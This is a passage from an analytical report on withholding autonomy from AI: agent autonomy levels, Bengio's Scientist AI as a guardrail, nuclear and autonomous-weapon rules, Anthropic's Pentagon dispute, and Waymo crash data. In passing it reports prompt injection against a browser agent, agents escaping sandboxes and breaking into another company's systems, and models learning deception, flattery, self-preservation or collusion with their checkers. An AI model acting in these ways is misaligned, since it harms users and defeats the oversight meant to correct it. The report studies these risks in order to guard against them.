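| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It labels a pair of records "duplicate" or "different", and a script does the rest |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and on what | It chooses "merge" and names two records |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It merges and corrects records until it judges the job done |
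| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own clean-up program and runs it |

To find out how risk changes along this scale, the four researchers collected statements about agents from research papers, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified fourteen values that agents might serve or harm, and judged how more autonomy would affect each. They concluded that the risk grows for nine of them, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expected more autonomy to bring both risks and benefits.

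"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) identifies safety as the main concern. Steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and an agent might devise a process that overrides a life-critical guardrail, such as one used in surgery. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. It would apply the same limit to any future artificial general intelligence.

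### Whether risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues present it as a finding that risk to people increases as users give up more control. But they didn't count accidents at each level of autonomy or test any agents, so the finding is their judgement after a lot of reading. In places they give little support for it. For instance, they mark the risk from humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explain only that systems at every level carry this risk. In another version of the paper, they acknowledge in a table summarising the values that the risk may or may not increase for some of them.

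Part of the claim is also true by definition, because the scale measures how much control people have handed over and one of the listed risks is loss of control. The claim needs evidence that handing over control leads to more deleted files, leaked secrets and injured people. Handing over control may not always increase harm, since Anthropic found fewer serious harmful actions in auto mode than under manual approval. The scale also leaves out what an agent can reach.

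Their argument about security is better. At the first four levels, developers choose the functions an agent can call, so they can review the list and remove, say, every way of contacting outsiders. Once a model writes its own code, they no longer have a complete list to review. The PocketOS accident fits this argument, since nobody would have listed "delete the storage volume" among the functions needed for the agent's task. This supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, that harm becomes harder to foresee and rule out when an agent can write and run code. That is a good reason to withhold code execution from agents that don't need it.

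### What "fully autonomous" covers

In the text, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels doesn't mention constraints. How much the proposal would forbid depends on whether the definition includes that phrase.

Under the table's wording, Claude Code counts as fully autonomous even when its user approves every command. CaMeL does too, because it writes and runs a short program for each request. A ban on both would be hard to defend, especially since CaMeL writes code as a safety measure.

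Under the text's wording, an agent inside a sandbox is only semi-autonomous, and the ban applies to systems with no firm limits, which few companies would admit to building. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents ran code far outside their sandboxes, so a developer may not know whether the ban covers a system until somebody has tested the barrier against that particular model. The narrow version of the ban would work best as a requirement that developers show their constraints hold. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this when they call for new methods to verify that agents can't override their limits.

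Neither wording covers an email assistant with fixed tools for searching, sending and deleting messages. Such an assistant is at the fourth level and writes no code, but it can still forward someone's password reset emails to a stranger.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

"Tool AI" was a precursor to Bengio's proposal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, about a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Among other criticisms, he argued that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to use it. A discussion post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the passage.

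Karnofsky divided the work into two steps. Agents and tools both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to a person. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and so could leave out the dangerous one, carrying out the action. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Drexler (2019) later made a related complaint in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a rational agent pursuing goals.

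Preventing an AI from acting protects people only if its answers are honest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that current training ensures this. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up human aims such as self-preservation, and one that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter or deceive them. Such a model could slant its advice even if it could only talk.

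They therefore break agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very little ability to act, and have no goals. A more detailed design followed in July 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal safety argument. Putting the two papers together, the system would work roughly as follows:

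1. Software sorts the training data into facts and claims. If someone wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the system records as a fact that someone wrote it. Whether it is true stays an open question.
2. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability.
3. An "inference machine" answers questions of the form "given X, how likely is Y?" by weighing the theories. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to the theory that a drug works and 30% to the theory that it doesn't, and the patient's chance of recovery is 80% under the first and 30% under the second. The answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%.
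4. Training rewards the model for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It removes the feedback that could teach a model to manipulate its users.
5. Ordinary, inspectable code decides whether to release each answer. It compares the predicted odds of harm if the answer goes out with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the odds rise by more than a set factor. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, for example, multiplies the odds by about 100.

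A forecast can also change what it forecasts, as when a candidate gains votes because they were predicted to win. The 2025 proposal is to deal with this by asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist.

### A check on agents

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists and to support research on building smarter AI safely. They also expect companies to keep building agents, so they propose using Scientist AI to check what those agents do. The guardrail code would query the model about an agent's proposed action just as it does about an answer. If an agent proposed deleting 4,000 customer records, the model would estimate the probability of various harms, and the code would block the deletion if the risk exceeded the firm's limit.

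Used this way, Scientist AI is no longer a substitute for the agent, which keeps its powers. It is an engineering control, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The improvement would be a checker with no reason to lie, which matters if agents and their checkers might one day collude. But an honest model could still misjudge what a user had agreed to, as auto mode's classifier did. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so it may also be expensive to run.

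### What the safety argument proves

In their July 2026 argument, Bengio and colleagues say that a model with a hidden aim would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many answers to cause serious harm. They argue that very few of the models that training could produce would do this by accident, and that training never pushes towards those few. Given these and some further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model.

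Suppose a harmful scheme needs ten answers to be wrong in one particular direction, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong that way. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten occurring together is one in ten billion. That figure doesn't apply if a single flaw can tilt all ten answers. The proof therefore depends heavily on such flaws being rare, which Bengio and colleagues argue but haven't measured.

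The argument also doesn't apply to harms that need only one wrong answer. Grigorev lost his database after approving one bad command, and an honest model that misunderstood his files might have approved it too. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their proof, along with deliberate misuse and any agent built on top of the model. They define safety by what the training data support, so the check can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. They also specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but give no method for doing it. That may be the hardest part, since much of what people know comes from what other people have written.

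*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's public announcement of the argument, describes it as based on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". It proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

### What exists so far

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropists. A year later, it had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a product, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that could attach to companies' models. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

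In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the original proposal, a non-technical overview, and an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. It listed no Scientist AI model. A firm that wants to replace its agent today therefore has to use an ordinary model restricted to giving advice, which lacks the protection against slanted advice that Scientist AI is supposed to offer.

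Demand for less autonomous AI has probably grown. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published two months after the attack on Hugging Face, treats the year's incidents as part of a longer history of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended.

### Why agents tend to win

In the best-known reply to tool AI, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools on both cost and intelligence.

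One argument against less autonomous AI is that people slow it down. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process. As the AI gets faster, review accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the temptation to remove the reviewer grows. People can also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where humans played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

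On intelligence, Gwern observes that a system learns more when it can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop early may need only a fraction of the patients of a fixed one. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose only to communicate.

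That proof is about performance and doesn't establish safety, because an agent that can hold back won't always do so, as Lemkin found. Many of Gwern's examples involve very limited powers, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine. A model can have those without an email account or an administrator's password. Bengio and colleagues think a system that only predicts could design good experiments for people to run. Neither side has settled the question, and a strong Scientist AI would be the most direct test.

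The cost argument is harder to answer, at least as a prediction, but it is weaker for some tasks. If a firm deletes old accounts once a month, it loses almost nothing by waiting an hour for a person to do it. But in high-frequency trading, firms that keep people in the loop will lose to those that don't.

### What the industry built

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Five were browser agents, which click and type on websites for their users. These operated at the top two of Feng's levels of autonomy, where the user approves occasional steps or only watches. Two of them, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. The browser agents that did ask for approval asked only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying.

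Chat assistants usually left more to the user, because they waited for a new message after each set of actions. People configured business agents closely beforehand, but once deployed, these agents often started work by themselves when an email arrived or a database changed. Four of the 30 ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the index, but very little had been published about its safety. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent itself and no outside testing. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could put commands for Comet in web pages and use crafted links to extract data from services connected to it. HubSpot's business agents could run just as independently, but they worked mainly on a company's internal data and tools, which limited the harm they could do elsewhere.

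The index can't show what share of all AI products are highly autonomous, because Staufer and colleagues excluded systems with little autonomy. They also relied on public information and did no testing, so some agents may have undocumented controls. The index does show that companies released widely used agents without waiting for the question of full autonomy to be settled. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that tech companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases by themselves. By the end of that year, payment was one of the steps at which browser agents asked for approval. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that making AI more agentic makes business sense and users want it.

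Appeals to developers are therefore unlikely to be enough, though none of this makes the agents safe. Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues likewise call for laws and international treaties. Replacing agents across the field needs that kind of enforcement, whereas a single firm can withhold a task from its own agent without persuading anyone else.

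### An adviser in a loop

Even if a government persuaded every developer to build only advisers, someone could still write a short program that repeatedly asks an adviser what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result. The adviser and the program together are an agent. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, intentionally or not. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan may well recommend being run in such a loop, because the AI itself is its owner's most effective resource.

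Withholding the power to act doesn't eliminate the hazard if anyone with access to the model can add that power back. The developer would also have to control access by running the model on its own computers, refusing to hand out copies, and watching for streams of questions that look like they come from an automated loop. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second Scientist AI judge whether each question or answer is too risky, but they concede that technical measures alone won't be enough.

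An AI that only gives advice can still cause harm if a person follows bad advice. In a comment below the reprint of Karnofsky's argument, one reader imagined a tool that offers to achieve world peace if the user presses Enter. Two years later, no people are left. Gwern also argues that a tool's summary may leave out an important drawback, and that the more people trust the tool, the less they check.

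Low autonomy also does not stop people who mean harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can do severe damage by misusing systems with little autonomy, and Bengio and colleagues give the design of bioweapons and the writing of tailored propaganda as examples. Withholding autonomy helps more when an attacker lacks time than when they lack knowledge. Someone who wants to break into a thousand websites may know how but lack the time, and a model that only gives advice saves them far less time than an agent that works unattended. Someone who has a laboratory but lacks a recipe needs only the answer, so the developer would have to withhold that answer or keep the knowledge out of the model.

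## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

People who want to keep some tasks away from AI permanently usually name launching nuclear weapons first and choosing whom to kill in battle second. Governments have made commitments about both, but most of these are weaker than they sound.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

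The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary. It doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check the other's systems. It matters mostly because both governments have now stated it publicly, which makes the opposite policy harder to announce.

US law isn't much firmer. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act, declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of those safeguards is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section contains no prohibition or penalty.

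In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision on using nuclear weapons. This is a broad commitment because it includes the warnings that reach the president. But a posture review is one administration's policy, and the next administration can replace it.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the ban has not advanced beyond committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

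Even if AI were completely banned from making launch decisions, it would still have a large influence over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, AI will probably enter the nuclear system first through early-warning sensors and tools that support decisions. The hazards it lists include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If software wrongly reports an attack and a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide believes it, the decision still counts as human-controlled under the 2024 statement. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, therefore calls a legal requirement for human oversight essential but insufficient.

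### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For other weapons, the main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds would qualify, while a missile that homes in on a ship an operator has picked is only semi-autonomous.

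The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been significant.

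Judgment is also a looser requirement than control, since the person who exercises it may never see the target. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through its review process. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended and that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures.

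Some weapons do not go through this review. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days after granting a waiver.

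In the hierarchy of controls, these measures are engineering and administrative controls around a hazard that the Pentagon has decided to keep. That choice is explicit in the glossary, which specifies that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The directive's scope also has gaps. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, criticizes the directive for covering only the Defense Department and not the CIA or the police. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so a military agent that broke into a power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, wouldn't need the three officials' approval.

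The Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. But the draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable. The Arms Control Association reports that the testing office that would have to check the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

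### The reported understanding of November 2026

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement about military AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

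The first of these versions could rule out a drone that selects its own targets. The last would allow thousands of such drones as long as a general had ordered the operation, so it would require little more than Directive 3000.09 already does.

The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so nobody outside them can settle which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. For now it is weaker than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, which at least has a text and an agreed subject.

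### Petrov's false alarm

The usual argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons relies on the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The cause of the alarm turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

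Petrov's decision shows that a warning system can give a false alarm with high confidence for a reason its designers missed, and that a person can catch the mistake using knowledge the system doesn't use. The satellite system had not been programmed to check whether five missiles were a plausible way to start a nuclear war.

The Petrov incident can't show how often people catch false alarms. Petrov later said he had never been sure he was right, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. He also could not have launched missiles himself. His superiors would still have had to believe the report, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a strike. A machine following a simple rule that radar must confirm any satellite warning might have done as well.

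Another single case supports the opposite conclusion. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was a fighter diving towards them, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing.

Petrov had advantages that the crew of the Vincennes lacked. He was in a bunker rather than a gunfight, and he had independent reasons to doubt the machine. Human judgment probably helps most in conditions like his. Approval prompts worked better in similar conditions, when requests were few and the reviewer took the possibility of error seriously. A rule that puts a person somewhere in the process doesn't by itself create these conditions.

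### Testing the reasons for a ban

Supporters of a permanent ban often give several reasons without distinguishing between them, but those reasons don't apply equally to nuclear launch and autonomous weapons.

One reason to withhold autonomy is that the act can't be undone, though this is as true of firing a bullet as of launching a nuclear weapon. Irreversibility raises the standard a decision-maker should meet, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a machine meets it better. The reason is much stronger when waiting keeps options open. A president who doubts a warning can wait and still retaliate later with missiles from submarines, whereas a launch on a false alarm is final. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't keep its options open by waiting, because being hit is also irreversible.

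Another reason to withhold launch authority from an AI is that realistic testing is impossible. To have 95% confidence that it would wrongly launch in fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms, engineers would need to see it handle about 3,000 realistic false alarms without a mistake. There have been only a handful of serious ones. In 1979, for instance, American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Engineers could simulate thousands more, but only with causes they had thought of, and nobody had thought of the sunlit clouds that set off a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

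People haven't passed such a test either, but officers have faced several real false alarms without starting a war. That record is short but relevant, and an AI would start with none. The reason to withhold autonomy is much weaker for a gun that defends a ship, because the navy can fire target missiles at it all year. Weapons that hunt for people in a city fall somewhere in between. Testers can build a mock town, but they can't easily reproduce frightened civilians or an enemy who has studied the weapon and dresses its soldiers to fool it. That supports withholding such weapons until testing improves, but not permanently.

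The third worry is that errors could escalate faster than people can respond. This happened on a smaller scale in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Two countries whose drones are reacting to each other have no shared authority that can pause both sides. If one drone misreads a manoeuvre and fires, the other side's drones may fire back before any officer knows there has been a mistake.

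Adding a human approver may not solve this, because the approver has to decide in the same short time. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot. Where speed is the problem, the better control is to slow down the whole encounter, for example by keeping autonomous weapons away from a tense border or forbidding them to return fire. For nuclear weapons, that would mean no longer planning to launch before the first incoming warheads land.

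Finally, a person must be answerable for what a weapon does, because a court can't punish a missile. Autonomous weapons can still meet this requirement, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon they chose to send, just as an owner is responsible for a dangerous dog. The Senate draft takes this approach by requiring "ultimate human responsibility". But blaming a commander for something they had no way to predict or stop is unfair and does little for safety, so the commander must be able to foresee how the weapon will behave.

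A decision to launch nuclear weapons could kill millions of people. It is a political decision, and citizens have a reasonable claim that someone they can vote out should make it. This claim involves more than having someone to blame, which would be of little use after a nuclear war. It would still hold if an AI became more accurate than any president. The argument from testing would fail after a breakthrough in testing, and the argument from speed depends on how countries deploy their forces. Answerability to voters is therefore the strongest basis for a permanent ban, at least in democracies.

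Nuclear launch is an easy case because all four reasons apply and an AI would add little that a state with surviving submarines needs. But withholding the launch decision from AI doesn't eliminate the hazard in Kletz's sense. The missiles are still there, and preventing their use after a false alarm depends on a tired person with a few minutes to decide.

### Arkin's case for lethal robots

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It has no fear or desire for revenge. It also needn't distort new information to fit earlier expectations, an error that Arkin thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

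Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check every strike against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them.

The survey shows that people fall well short, but not that machines would do better. A governor can enforce "do not shoot civilians" only if the robot can recognise a civilian, and much of the law depends on harder judgements. A soldier may surrender with a gesture the software has never encountered. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and sensors can't measure whether it is. Machines may also fail together, because every copy of a targeting model shares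 its flaws, so the harm could spread much further than that done by one vengeful soldier.

Obedience is not always good for civilians. A robot without anger would also lack the reluctance that sometimes leads soldiers to refuse an illegal order. It would refuse only if its owner had built in a refusal, which a government planning a massacre would not do.

Arkin's claim was conditional from the start. He expected robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and he has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they can meet the standard he describes. His argument is therefore a good one against a permanent ban on every autonomous weapon, but it does little to support deploying them now. A military that wanted to act on it would have to show that a particular weapon, in a particular setting, harms fewer civilians than its own troops do. The argument also does not support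 automating nuclear launch, because soldiers have no record of misconduct there for a machine to improve on.

### The cost of slower decisions

Withholding autonomy from weapons can also lose battles. Eight anti-ship missiles flying at 300 metres a second would reach a ship from 25 kilometres away in about 83 seconds. An officer who had to approve every interception would have about ten seconds for each, with no time left for the interceptors to fly. This is why Directive 3000.09 exempts such defences from senior review. The exemption seems right because the targets are objects rather than people, an operator can intervene, and the navy can test the system.

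Withholding autonomy is harder to justify for attack drones. A drone that needs an operator's approval can't attack once the enemy jams its radio link, and a country that accepts this limit may face one that doesn't. Soldiers then die because of the limit, and their deaths should count too. But nobody can call back a jammed drone that is allowed to choose its own targets. Confining such drones to small areas with few civilians, and to targets such as tanks, would keep much of the military benefit.

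The Pentagon's leaders now strongly favour speed. Basumallik and colleagues report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new top-level command for autonomous warfare (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

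Some strategists have extended the argument to nuclear weapons. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warned that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an automated system with preplanned responses. The problem is real, but submarines are a better answer because they let a country retaliate after an attack. A country with that ability may lose many of its land-based missiles by waiting, but a single error by an automated system could start a nuclear war that destroys it.

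### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Because the law permits autonomous weapons, Anthropic tried to withhold its AI from them by contract. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

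The talks broke down in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. The rulings can both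 stand because they concern different statutes, but Anthropic remains blacklisted under the second.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

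Apart from the label, the government has a serious argument. Voters choose the officials who run the military, and nobody elected Anthropic. An army also has reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a model during a war, and the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows its product's limits and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Both sides can be right, and the Pentagon could have respected both arguments by buying from someone else without penalising Anthropic's business with other contractors.

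The contract terms would have been a fairly weak safety control anyway. A promise about use is an administrative control, and a developer can't easily check what happens on a classified network. The terms would also have needed a definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. A technical limit, such as a model that refuses to select human targets, would be harder to ignore, but it would also give the developer the kind of influence over a military system that the court treated as a risk.

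Even a working limit would cover only Claude. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. If Anthropic wins its case, it will be able to refuse certain uses without being blacklisted, but the Pentagon could still build the same weapons with another company's model. Keeping AI out of these weapons altogether would take a law, and the bill now before Congress calls for more autonomy.

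## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

The harm done by withholding autonomy is much easier to estimate for driverless cars than for military drones, where nobody can measure how many soldiers would die because a drone had to wait for an operator's approval. Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the US government, police record many of the crashes that human drivers have, and one company publishes how far its cars drive. A city that keeps driverless cars off its streets can therefore estimate how many injuries it is accepting by doing so.

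That company is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

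| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and assume that the human baseline is exactly right. The top row has the widest range because it is based on three crashes, but even the pessimistic end of that range is a large improvement on the human baseline.

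Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes. Human drivers would have had 169, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of its total injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running red lights, but it can do little to keep an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

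The advantage has persisted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews earlier comparisons, reports that Waymo already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles.

### How the human baseline was built

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state police records and total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo weights this baseline towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the US road safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this increase, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments for underreporting.

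One obvious concern is that Waymo chose the baseline itself. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars, some of which were being tested with a person on board, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes among that 22% with ordinary police records, without correcting for unreported crashes.

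Over 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% range 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the organization's president said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

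The two baselines for San Francisco differ about fivefold. Waymo expects human drivers there to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's baseline gives extra weight to the busiest streets while IIHS's covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is right in principle, since its cars do spend their time on busy streets, but the size of the gap shows how much the baseline depends on this adjustment. Comparing Waymo's full rate of 0.67 with IIHS's low baseline is harsh on Waymo, but its cars still have 47% fewer injury crashes per mile.

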